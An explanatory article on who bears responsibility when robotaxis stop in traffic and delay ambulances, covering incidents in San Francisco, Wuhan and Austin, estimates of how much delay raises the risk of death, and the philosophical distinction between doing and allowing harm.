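# Responsibility for deaths that autonomous systems contribute to by not moving or not acting

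## What happens when an autonomous vehicle stops in the wrong place?

An autonomous vehicle drives itself, with no human inside driving or watching the road. Companies in the United States and China run fleets of these vehicles as taxis, usually called robotaxis, and the company that runs a fleet is its operator. Waymo, an American operator owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

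Most public argument about the safety of autonomous vehicles concerns crashes, but these vehicles can also cause harm without crashing. A vehicle that stops in a traffic lane and stays there holds up the traffic behind it, which sometimes includes an ambulance or a fire engine. If a patient dies after such a delay, the vehicle may have contributed to the death. Who should be held responsible depends first on why the vehicle stopped and who could have moved it.

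### Why the vehicle stops

A driving system detects the objects around it, predicts where they will go and plans a path between them, assigning a level of confidence to each step. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when the system determines that it cannot continue safely within its operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions it was built for. The vehicle then tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state defined in the engineering standard SAE J3016. Typically it slows, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. *Automated vehicles* (2026) sorts the triggers into technical faults, reaching the edge of the design domain, and events that nobody anticipated.

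The reasoning is that a stationary vehicle is unlikely to hit anything, which is hard to fault for a car whose sensors fail in heavy rain. But "minimal" risk means only the least risk among the options open to the vehicle at that moment, and that risk may still be high. *Automated vehicles* assumes that the system picks the least risky manoeuvre, but not that the vehicle ends up somewhere acceptable. A hard shoulder is usually the best place to stop, and a live motorway lane is usually not considered safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) goes further and does not count a stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre if the vehicle makes it without analysing its surroundings.

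Developers have framed safety mainly as avoiding collisions. Tandon and colleagues conclude from a set of stopping incidents that fallback planning can put the vehicle's own risk first and neglect everyone who has to get round it. Such planning would not normally account for an ambulance three streets away.

Developers have reasons for accepting that their cars sometimes stop in the wrong place. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes "defaulting to inaction" as their answer to rare situations that they cannot list in advance. The car stops and waits for instructions, which is usually a minor annoyance to other drivers. Cautious driving also seems to reduce damage. In a 2023 study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's driverless cars had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than typical human drivers over 3.8 million miles.

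### Who can get it moving again

A car that stops and waits is often waiting for remote assistance, in which a person advises or redirects the vehicle without driving it. Waymo's remote agents do not watch the cars continuously. They answer specific requests from the driving system, which can use or reject their answers. Waymo said about 70 agents were on duty worldwide, which is roughly one for every 43 cars. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only one group of these agents, the Event Response Team in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle.

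Remote assistance practices differ between companies, and outsiders know little about them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies it questioned declined to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Tesla said that its staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Several companies said that their vehicles go to a minimal risk condition if they cannot reach a remote assistant in time. A remote link can therefore get a stopped car moving, but a slow or broken link can also cause a car to stop. Remote staff can also give wrong advice. The Texas Tribune reported a preliminary federal finding that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 because a remote agent had told it that it could.

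Several parties are involved in any one stop. The manufacturer of the driving system sets the conditions under which the vehicle will stop. The operator, which at Waymo is the same company, chooses how many vehicles to run, where, and with how many remote staff. A passenger can call for help or get out but cannot drive, and often there is no passenger. The city manages the streets and dispatches the ambulances, yet may have no say over whether the vehicles run there. State agencies issue the permits in California, and Texas barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles in 2017. Police, fire and ambulance crews may find the car in their way. They can wave a human driver on, but slides in the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) set out a chain of people who might be needed to clear one driverless car, from the 911 dispatcher through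 the company's customer service and remote adviser to its field staff and the police.

### San Francisco, August 2023: a patient who died

On 14 August 2023 a city bus struck Sammy Davis, 69, near the corner of Seventh and Harrison Streets in San Francisco. He had severe head and leg injuries. Two robotaxis belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, had stopped close to the scene. Davis died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching hospital.

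Two internal fire department reports, which Forbes obtained through a records request, partly blamed the cars. Paramedics wrote that they had the patient ready for transport but could not leave at first because the Cruise vehicles were not moving. "This delay, no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor patient outcome," according to one report. According to Silicon Republic's *US reports claim Cruise robotaxis delayed ambulance at fatal accident* (2023), the reports also described the two cars blocking the only open lanes and police trying and failing to take manual control of them.

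Cruise denied all of it in a statement that TechSpot (2023) quoted. The company said that the first car drove off when the light turned green, and that the second stayed in its lane to yield to the crews directing traffic while vehicles kept passing on its right. The ambulance passed the stopped car about 90 seconds after crews had loaded the patient, and Cruise insisted that its car never impeded the ambulance. A police vehicle in another lane also had to move.

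The most careful reconstruction, by Understanding AI, supports neither side fully. Cruise showed Understanding AI video in which both cars stood in the same lane, one behind the other, so the claim of two blocked lanes looks wrong. Other cars squeezed by on the right, but the reporter was unsure whether an ambulance would have fitted. The rear car stood still for more than six minutes, including about one minute after the patient was aboard the ambulance. A fire truck then backed up and let the ambulance out on the left. The disputed delay is therefore between zero and a minute and a half. Two emergency physicians thought one minute was unlikely to make a difference to someone so badly hurt, but as far as the article shows, neither had treated him. The reporter added that nobody will ever know for sure.

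Later, in September 2023, the fire department and the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) issued a joint statement. Gizmodo's *A Robotaxi Was Blamed for a San Francisco Man's Death* quotes it as saying that the fire chief "has not attributed this pedestrian death to Cruise AVs", and SFist (2023) reports that the agencies called press accounts to the contrary "inaccurate". The statement addresses what the chief had or had not asserted, and contains no medical finding on the delay. SFMTA also runs the buses, one of which had hit Davis.

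Later accounts have made the officials' statement sound more definite. Gizmodo wrote that officials had clarified that Cruise was "specifically not at fault". *Incident 563* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, goes further and reports that city officials said the delay did not contribute to the death. The quoted words support neither that claim nor the paramedics' opposite claim, which their own department's chief did not adopt.

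### San Francisco, December 2025: a fleet that waited

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross and wait for the answer before moving. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state, that these requests began to far exceed their normal volume at about 5 p.m. Answers slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

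Accounts differ widely on how many Waymo robotaxis stalled during the power cut. At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo did not give a number and acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, reports that the power cut stalled "thousands of Waymo robotaxis". *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), puts the number at over 1,500.

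According to Waymo's 30 January filing, 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., and together they logged 1,593 stoppage events. The figure of about 1,500 is therefore the number of stops. At most 829 cars stopped, and the average was nearly two stops per vehicle in the area. "Thousands" of stalled cars would have been close to Waymo's entire fleet across all its cities.

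Regulations define a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that the total includes waits caused by ordinary congestion, and that nobody can tell whether help was needed without reviewing each stop. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, required someone to retrieve the car, though Waymo's figure includes cars that had parked out of the way. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports the company's statement that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. The rule for dark signals therefore worked in most places but failed in many at the same time.

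For the emergency services the trouble was in getting an answer. The details are in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments too. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in all. One staff member stayed on the line for 53 minutes, most of it on hold; this is the source of the widely repeated claim that the city waited 53 minutes. The fire department's dispatch records show three incidents:

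- At the burning substation, firefighters had to spend time relocating a Waymo so that more units could get in.
- An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. for an address near Natoma and Seventh Streets and met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo fully blocked Grant Avenue while a second unit was on its way to a building fire. The first unit had already arrived, within four minutes. A dispatcher who was on hold at 5:45 was still on hold at 5:53.

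The ambulance case is by far the most serious of these, but the filing omits the most important details: who the patient was, how ill they were, and what became of them. Waymo did not provide these details either. It wrote that it could not speculate about first responders' experience and that it knew of two cars they had moved by hand, while the city had documented at least four. At a hearing of the city's supervisors in March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised but declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

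### Wuhan, March 2026: the same failure on another continent

San Francisco had already had a similar incident in 2023, when around ten Cruise robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach. Cruise blamed a festival that had overloaded the mobile network. The largest comparable case outside the United States came on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, China, where cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, halted in the middle of main roads. Reuters (2026) reported that police attributed it to a "system failure" and that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives 80 to 100, and explains that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal risk strategy and made them stop where they were.

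Here the stops did lead to crashes, several of them rear-end collisions by drivers who could not swerve in time, though police reported no injuries. Passengers were trapped on elevated roads for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). The Republic reports that some could open the doors but were afraid to step out into moving traffic. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) found that the service was running again in some outlying districts and that the company had still said nothing about the cause. The lost-link explanation therefore comes from the press, and Baidu has not confirmed it.

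In both Wuhan and San Francisco, every car depended on one remote service, so when that service failed or fell behind, the whole fleet had the same problem in the same hour. Human drivers also get in the way, but they do not all depend on a single service.

### Austin, March 2026: two minutes at a mass shooting

In the early hours of 1 March 2026, a gunman in Austin's bar district killed three people and wounded more than a dozen. A Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger nearby stopped across the street in front of an ambulance, and a bystander's video of this spread widely. A police officer spoke to the company through the car's speaker, then got in and drove the car into a parking garage.

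The two minutes reported in this case, which the Texas Tribune took from the video, run from the officer's arrival until the car was gone. They do not include the time the ambulance had already been waiting. The ambulance service's spokesperson, Captain Christa Stedman, said in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* that the car "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance" and that crews resolved the problem without a significant impact on patient care. The Tribune reported that the ambulance sought another route. There is no strong reason to doubt Stedman, whose service had little to gain from protecting Waymo, but hers was an early assessment, not a review of patients' records. The outcome was also partly luck, because an officer trained to take over such a car was on hand and got it to respond.

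*Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes body camera footage of a deputy constable in Dallas driving an empty Waymo out of the way after a fatal gas explosion.

### What the records can and cannot show

The fullest records come from San Francisco's firefighters, who write up such encounters as "Unusual Occurrence" reports. In a January 2023 report published by Mission Local, a firefighter shouts at a Cruise car rolling into a fire scene, bangs on its hood and finally smashes its window to make it stop. Understanding AI counted at least 68 incidents in the reports that Forbes obtained that year, and the fire department cited more than 70.

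By July 2026 the department held 31 internal documents, its spokesman Mariano Elias told ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). An officer writes each one and sends it to a deputy chief, who collects them and takes them up with the companies. The count is unrelated to the 31 hotline calls during the blackout. Elias gave no starting date for it, so the fall from 70 to 31 doesn't show an improvement. He also described a recurring failure in the reports, in which an engine and a Waymo end up nose to nose because the car stops when it detects the siren.

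These documents show that obstructions happen and how, but they are much weaker evidence of how often. Crews write reports when they have time. SFMTA counted 42 incidents during the blackout, compared with six the previous Saturday, but warned that the blackout count was probably far too low because staff had put other work ahead of filing reports. The agency added that it could not easily separate the effect of the stranded cars from that of the power cut. Austin's public list of 230 problems since 2023 mixes obstructions with collisions and near misses.

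There is also no baseline to compare the numbers with. Understanding AI divided the 2023 incidents by the distance driven and got fewer than one for every 60,000 miles. But most miles involve no emergency vehicle, and nobody has published the useful rate, which would be obstructions per encounter with one. No city keeps matching records for human drivers, who also block ambulances, and do so commonly according to physicians interviewed for the article. The reporter thought robotaxis were the bigger nuisance but acknowledged that this was a guess. In July 2026 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, wrote to developers of a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders, which again establishes only that interference happens.

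The operators have better data, including where each car stood still and for how long, to the second. But Waymo has claimed confidentiality for its regular stoppage reports and released the blackout totals as an exception. The hospital has the record of what happened to the patient. Someone would have to combine the operator's data with the hospital's records to learn whether an obstruction had caused a death.

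### Why the harm is hard to assign

If the patient near Natoma Street whose ambulance came 40 minutes late had died, an investigator would have had no collision to work backwards from, because the Waymo in the road had hit nothing. Nor could the investigator have found the person who decided to block the street, because nobody did. Engineers had written a general rule that a car should wait for confirmation when unsure, managers had set the number of agents who would give it, and that evening there were more requests than the agents could handle. The closest thing to a specific decision was to suspend service at 5:55 p.m. rather than an hour earlier, and that decision concerned the whole fleet.

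Others also contributed to the delay. The electricity company's substation had caught fire, traffic signals were out, the streets were jammed, and 911 operators were handling about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day. Waymo could point to each of these problems, and they may well account for some of the delay.

Even a full account of that evening would not settle whether the patient would have lived if the ambulance had come on time. The physicians who considered Davis's case could say only that the delay was unlikely to have made a difference. A delay of 40 minutes is also very different from a delay of one. For a single patient the answer is nearly always a probability that depends on the illness and the length of the delay.

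## How much does a delay raise the chance of death?

Delay matters most in cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping blood. Earlier studies put the loss of survival at about 5 to 12 per cent for each minute of delay, and *Timing is survival*, a 2026 modelling paper on Norwegian ambulances, uses 7 per cent. In its model the chance of survival at time t is

S(t) = S₀ × (1 − r)^(t − t₀)

where t₀ is the usual response time, S₀ is the chance of survival at that time and r is the loss per minute. At 7 per cent a minute, a patient who waits five minutes longer than usual keeps about 70 per cent of the original chance. The range in the literature gives anything from 53 to 77 per cent. After 40 extra minutes, the length of the Natoma Street delay in San Francisco, only about 5 per cent of the original chance is left.

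These percentages are relative to a chance of survival that may already be small. Suppose 10 in 100 patients would survive with the usual response time, and five more minutes cut that to 7. Deaths rise from 90 to 93, so the delay reduces the chance of survival by 30% but raises the risk of death by only three percentage points.

How much a delay lowers the chance of survival also depends on what happens before the ambulance comes. Søren Mikkelsen, whose 2026 research on cardiac arrest is described by the University of Southern Denmark, thinks the deciding factor is how quickly someone starts resuscitation. If a neighbour is already doing chest compressions, a blocked ambulance probably lowers the patient's chance of survival by less than the model implies.

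Raw figures can make delay look far more deadly. IANS's *Patients in most critical US emergencies increasingly waiting 30 minutes or longer* (2026) reports a Washington Post analysis of American emergency calls. Among suspected cardiac arrests in 2025, about 14 per cent of patients died at the scene when the ambulance came within five minutes, 52 per cent when it came within 10 and nearly 67 per cent when it came within 20. These figures exclude patients who died later in hospital and are not adjusted for differences between the patients who got fast and slow ambulances.

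### Why the estimates disagree

For other emergencies the evidence is weaker, and some of it seems to link faster arrival with more deaths. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Ambulance response time and patients’ outcome* (2023) covers ambulance dispatches to life-threatening emergencies from 2017 to 2021. Patients were least likely to be alive after 30 days when the ambulance had arrived within 12 minutes. The likely explanation is confounding by indication: dispatchers send the nearest crew in the greatest hurry to the sickest patients, and the institute could not adjust for that. In *Association of ambulance and helicopter response times with patient survival*, Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) list this confounding among the reasons the literature may not support firm conclusions. They describe the evidence for a benefit from the shortest possible response as sparse outside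 cardiac arrest and trauma.

Adjusting for differences between patients helps only partly. Researchers in Copenhagen adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and the symptoms callers described, and found no link between response time and death within 30 days, except in cardiac arrest. This may mean that a few minutes rarely matter in a city with quick ambulances, but it may equally mean that dispatchers know things about severity that the records do not capture.

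Confounding can also exaggerate the effect. James Byrne of Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto and his team studied car crashes in nearly 2,300 American counties and found 46 per cent higher odds of death where the response took five minutes longer, for example 12 minutes instead of seven (Medical Xpress, 2019). Counties with slow ambulances may also have faster roads and more distant trauma centres, which could explain some of the difference. The review *Prehospital Care Post-Road-Crash* describes a Spanish study of more than 1,400 road accidents, in which a response ten minutes faster was also associated with a probability of death one third lower.

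The added risk may also differ from minute to minute. *Response time effectiveness* reports that in one American city's ambulance system, 0.51 per cent of patients died when the response took under five minutes and 1.58 per cent when it took longer, but the risk was roughly flat beyond five minutes. If that pattern is right, a robotaxi that delays an ambulance from four minutes to six raises the risk of death more than one that delays it from eight to ten. However, the study included only 71 deaths, and the median response times of survivors and non-survivors differed by only 0.4 minutes.

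The mix of patients probably explains most of the remaining disagreement. NAEMT, the American association of emergency medical technicians, cites a 2024 study of more than 1.7 million patient encounters in which only 6.9 per cent of responses led to time-critical treatment. Suppose a delay adds three percentage points to the risk of death for those patients and nothing for everyone else. The average effect over all calls is then about 0.2 points, which a study could easily miss. A tiny average effect is therefore compatible with a large effect on a few patients, so an estimate for all calls can't be used for time-critical ones, or the reverse.

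### Delays that have nothing to do with the patient

The best way to avoid confounding is to study delays whose cause is unrelated to how ill the patient is. Road closures for marathons come close to meeting this condition. Anupam Jena and colleagues published the best-known study of this kind in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2017. They used records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, on patients aged 65 and over who went into hospital with a heart attack or cardiac arrest in 11 cities between 2002 and 2012. They compared patients admitted on marathon days with those admitted on the same weekday in the five weeks before and after, and with those in nearby areas that the race did not affect.

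On marathon days, 323 of 1,145 patients (28.2 per cent) died within 30 days, compared with 2,757 of 11,074 (24.9 per cent) on other days. The difference is 3.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 6.0). Morning ambulance journeys from the scene to the hospital took 4.4 minutes longer on race days, but the researchers found no delay in the evenings, after the roads had reopened. The marathon did not seem to bring in a different sort of patient, since the number of admissions hardly changed and the pattern persisted among people with five or more chronic illnesses, who are unlikely to have travelled to a race.

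The 4.4-minute ambulance delay does not account for the whole 3.3-point rise in deaths, because some of the extra deaths were among patients who drove themselves to hospital. Wood, in *Running a Risk*, quotes Jena as saying that a quarter of the patients did so and that their delays were probably much longer than the ambulances'. The study is still closer to the robotaxi problem than any other, because in both cases something in the road delays patients regardless of their condition.

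Other researchers have used crew shortages in the same way. *Using machine learning to assess the extent of busy ambulances* compares nearby incidents in Central Norway that differed in how likely the closest ambulance was to be out already. Across 216,787 incidents, each ten-percentage-point increase in that likelihood was associated with a delay of 0.60 minutes. Because these delays are nearly random, researchers can use them to study how delay affects the chance of death.

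The University of Surrey's *NHS patients are more likely to die* describes an English study of more than 11 million ambulance journeys between 2013 and 2018, by researchers at Surrey and York. When unexpected sickness among crews was higher than usual, deaths within 24 hours of reaching hospital rose by 0.78 per cent. Planned leave had no comparable effect. The increase appears to be relative, so the absolute effect per patient is very small, but it is an average over everyone who travelled. It may also reflect causes other than delay, such as tired or unfamiliar crews.

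A delay after paramedics reach the patient may also matter. *The influence of ambulance offload time on 30‐day risks of death* covers 213,544 people with chest pain, some of whom had to wait in the ambulance until a hospital could take them. These patients already had trained people beside them, as Sammy Davis did in San Francisco. Even so, after adjustment, 1.57 per cent of those in the third with the longest waits died within 30 days, against 1.29 per cent in the third with the shortest, a difference of 0.28 percentage points.

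### The attributable share

To get from these figures to a single death, one needs the attributable share, which is the fraction of deaths among delayed patients that would not have occurred without the delay:

attributable share = (risk with delay − risk without delay) ÷ risk with delay

If a stopped vehicle delayed the ambulances of 100 heart patients, the marathon figures, rounded to whole people, imply that 28 would die, including 25 who would have died without the delay. That makes three extra deaths. If all anyone knows about a dead patient is that they belonged to this group, the chance that the delay caused the death is therefore 3 in 28, or about 11 per cent. The unrounded data give 12 per cent, with a range of roughly 2 to 21 per cent based on the confidence interval for the risk difference.

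Applying the same formula to the other studies gives very different shares:

| Patients | Delay compared | Attributable share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest, 10% survival at the usual response time | 5 minutes, at 7% loss per minute | 3% | *Timing is survival* (model) |
| Heart patients aged 65 and over | Marathon day against ordinary day | 12% | Jena and colleagues |
| Chest pain | Longest against shortest hospital handover | 18% | *The influence of ambulance offload time on 30‐day risks of death* |
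| US road crashes | 5 minutes | about 32%, if few of the injured die | Medical Xpress |
| All emergencies in one US city | Over against under 5 minutes | 68%, unadjusted | *Response time effectiveness* |

The share of deaths due to the delay depends on the underlying risk as well as on the delay. In cardiac arrest the delay does great damage, but most of the patients would have died anyway, so few of the deaths are due to it. Among patients who nearly always recover, a small absolute increase in risk can account for most of the deaths. The share exceeds 50 per cent only when the delay more than doubles the risk of death, which matters because civil courts generally ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm. Only one figure in the table exceeds 50 per cent, and it comes from the study with the least protection against confounding.

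The 11 per cent is an average over patients with hopeless injuries and patients for whom a minute decided whether they lived, so a doctor who knew the details of a case could move it a long way up or down. It also assumes that the delay saved nobody. If the delay had killed five of the hundred patients and saved two, there would still be 28 deaths instead of 25, but the delay would have caused 5 of the 28 rather than 3. A blocked road seems unlikely to save anyone, but the totals cannot rule it out.

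### Estimating a fleet's yearly toll

The same reasoning gives the number of deaths to expect from a whole fleet. It needs four inputs:

expected deaths per year = miles per year × obstructions per mile × share that delay a time-critical patient × added risk of death per delay

Only the mileage is well known. Waymo (2026) reports a total of more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026. The total reached 271.3 million by the end of June, a pace of about 200 million a year.

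A 2023 calculation by Understanding AI gives an upper estimate of one obstruction for every 60,000 miles. Dividing the 82.4 million miles Waymo had driven in the San Francisco Bay Area by the 31 reports the city's fire department held in July 2026 gives a lower estimate of one for every 2.7 million miles. Neither estimate is reliable, because the 2023 count included every sort of interference with firefighters and the 31 reports are undated and incomplete.

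The share of obstructions that delay a time-critical patient is even harder to estimate. The middle value is the 6.9 per cent above. The high value is 26.4 per cent, the share of American emergency calls that involved serious injuries in a study reported by EMS1, a trade news site. The low value, 1 per cent, is a guess that allows for obstructions that hold up a police car or a fire engine, or last only seconds.

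The high value for the added risk is three percentage points, as in the running example. The low value is about 0.2 points for a one-minute delay, which is the bottom of the marathon study's confidence interval, 0.7 points, divided by 4.4 minutes. The middle value of one point is an assumption.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per year | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million |
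| Miles per obstruction | 2.7 million | 400,000 | 60,000 |
| Obstructions per year | about 75 | 500 | about 3,300 |
| Share that delay a time-critical patient | 1% | 6.9% | 26.4% |
| Time-critical patients delayed per year | fewer than 1 | about 35 | about 870 |
| Added risk of death per delay | 0.2 points | 1 point | 3 points |
| Expected deaths per year | about 0.0015 | about 0.35 | about 26 |

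The middle column works out to one death every three years. The outer columns differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, which reflects how little anyone knows. Each outer column assumes that every uncertain input is extreme in the same direction, so the truth probably lies well inside that range. A calculation that uses a figure from a study of all emergencies, such as the English one, has to leave out the third input, because that average already includes the patients for whom minutes do not matter.

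A yearly average also doesn't show the days when delays are unusually frequent or long. The 42 incidents during the San Francisco blackout equal a twelfth of the middle estimate for the whole fleet over a year, and delays on such a day can be far longer than one or five minutes.

The most important missing number is how often human drivers block ambulances. The table gives the deaths that obstructions by robotaxis would contribute to, but the harm robotaxis add depends on how much more often they block ambulances than the drivers they replace. If human drivers block ambulances half as often per mile as robotaxis do, half of the deaths in the table are extra, and if they block them just as often, none are.

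General figures on ambulance delays don't show how often human-driven cars block ambulances per mile driven. *Frequency and Type of National Emergency Medical System Delays From 2017–2022* reports that more than a tenth of American calls were delayed in every year after 2017. According to IANS, dispatchers reported more than 72,000 delays in 2025 because no ambulance was free. *When Every Minute Counts, More 911 Callers Are Waiting For Help* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that one in 39 critical calls now waits half an hour or longer. Robotaxis are thus a small part of the problem.

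### The crashes that robotaxis avoid

A comparison with human drivers does exist for crashes. In its latest analysis, Waymo compares its cars' crash rate over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the rate for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 per cent fewer, or a reduction of 841 crashes. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 per cent fewer, a reduction of 55.

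The company chose the method, but the result does not depend on one favourable choice. The human injury rate includes an upward correction for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body that insurers fund, separately counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), although the robotaxis did worse in Austin.

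At 200 million miles a year, Waymo's figures imply about 40 fewer crashes a year that cause a serious injury or death. The company does not report deaths separately in this comparison. If one in ten of those crashes would have killed someone, the cars prevent about four deaths a year. That is more than ten times the middle estimate of deaths from obstructions, but the high estimate is several times the number prevented. On present evidence, the cars are much more likely to reduce deaths overall than to increase them. These estimates cannot settle the moral question of whether lives saved on one street can make up for a life lost on another.

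Obstruction deaths could not appear in Waymo's crash figures, because a patient who dies in an ambulance behind a stopped robotaxi has not been in a crash. Even among crashes, Waymo counts only those in which something touched its vehicle while the vehicle was in traffic, to match police data on human drivers. It leaves out crashes that one of its cars may have contributed to without contact.

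## Is blocking a road doing harm or only allowing it?

Robotaxis probably prevent more deaths by avoiding crashes than they contribute to by blocking ambulances. Whether that excuses the blocked ambulances depends partly on whether a car that blocks one harms the patient or only allows the harm. Most people think doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives an example by the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a driver is taking five people to hospital for a life-saving anti-venom and can arrive in time only by running over someone who is in the way. Killing that person seems wrong. But a rescuer who cannot reach everyone can justifiably save five strangers and leave one to drown.

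If a stopped robotaxi merely allows a patient to die, its operator can cite the crashes that its cars avoid, much as a rescuer who lets one person die can cite the five people saved instead. Lives saved elsewhere count for much less if the car kills the patient.

This does not make every failure to help forgivable. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. Warren Quinn replied that killing and letting die differ in how much justification they need, so an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can be equally bad. An operator that carelessly leaves a car in front of an ambulance may therefore deserve as much criticism as one whose car hits somebody. The distinction matters most when the operator has a good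 reason for the way its cars behave, as Waymo does if cautious stopping prevents crashes.

### Four cases

Philosophers have proposed several ways to draw the line, and four cases show how they differ:

- A robotaxi turns into a lane ahead of an ambulance and stops there.
- A robotaxi has stood at a junction for ten minutes, unable to proceed, when an ambulance comes up behind it.
- An automatic emergency brake does not engage, and a car with a distracted human at the wheel hits a pedestrian.
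- A heart monitor at a patient's bedside stays silent when the patient's heart stops.

In each case someone dies who would have lived if the machine had worked differently. The philosophers mostly wrote about people, so it is simplest to treat the machine's behaviour as the conduct of the company behind it, and to leave aside for now whether anyone deserves blame. Kamm argues that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can. If so, prohibitions based on what victims are owed also apply to machines, though prohibitions based on the agent's own point of view may not.

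Philippa Foot, who devised the original trolley problem, distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by how the agent affects the sequence of events that leads to the harm. On her account, an agent does harm by starting the sequence, or by sustaining it when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent allows harm by failing to step in, or by removing a barrier that would have stopped the sequence. Foot calls removing a barrier "enabling".

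A monitor that stays silent fails to step in. So does an automatic brake that does not engage while a human is driving, because the driver set the car moving. A driving system that fails to brake is different, because it has been driving the car towards the pedestrian. The ambulance cases are harder to classify. The patient's illness began before the robotaxi arrived, and a car that turns into the lane removes a barrier to the illness by holding up help that was on its way, which looks like enabling. But the illness continues when it would otherwise have stopped, which is how Foot describes sustaining. Fiona Woollard has criticised Foot's account because it does not explain how to tell enabling from sustaining, or why enabling belongs with failing to step in.

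Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. The agent did the harm if that contribution was an action, by the agent or by some object, and allowed it if the contribution was a failure to prevent the harm. Quinn therefore treats removing a barrier as doing harm, since it takes an action. The car that turns in front of the ambulance does harm, and the stalled car seems only to allow it.

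Quinn makes an exception that could change the verdict on the stalled car. Suppose you are on a train heading towards drowning people you want to save, and you see someone tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you let it run to reach the drowning people. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, because the train is acting on your behalf. You would merely allow the death if you had some other reason for not stopping the train and would not have minded someone else stopping it. An operator does want its car to stand still while a remote agent checks that the way is clear. But it presumably does not mind if a police officer moves the car, as one did in Austin, so by this test blocking the road still only allows the harm.

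Even the case of the car that turns into the lane is less clear than it looks. The turn matters only because it leaves the car standing there, so the standing may be the more direct contribution to the death. If it is, and if standing still is inaction, the company merely allowed the death. But by the same reasoning, a driver who parks on a diver's air hose merely allows the diver to suffocate, which is hard to believe. A heavy object seems able to do harm just by being in the wrong place.

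Jonathan Bennett gives the example of a man who finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. She can breathe if he moves at all, and she will suffocate if he stays still. Bennett calls someone's conduct "positively relevant" to a harm, meaning that they do the harm, if most of the other things they could have done would have avoided it. By this test, a stalled car with open road ahead would do harm, while a car boxed in by traffic would not. Quinn objected with the case of Henry, who must move to stop dust from settling on an electric circuit and setting off a bomb. Bennett's test implies that Henry does harm by keeping still, which seems wrong. But the stalled robotaxi is more like the man on the woman's chest, because the car itself is the obstacle.

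On Woollard's account, an agent does harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts connects the agent's conduct to a harmful effect on something that belongs to the victim. A boulder rolling down a hill is a substantial fact, but the absence of a wall in its path is normally only a condition for the harm, unless the missing wall belonged to the victim.

On Woollard's account, the two robotaxis are probably the same kind of case, because a car standing in a lane is a substantial fact whether it got there a second ago or an hour ago. The chain runs from the car to the halted ambulance and then to an absence, the treatment the patient does not get. It is complete only if that treatment in some sense belonged to the patient. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a critical review of Woollard's book, argues that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm.

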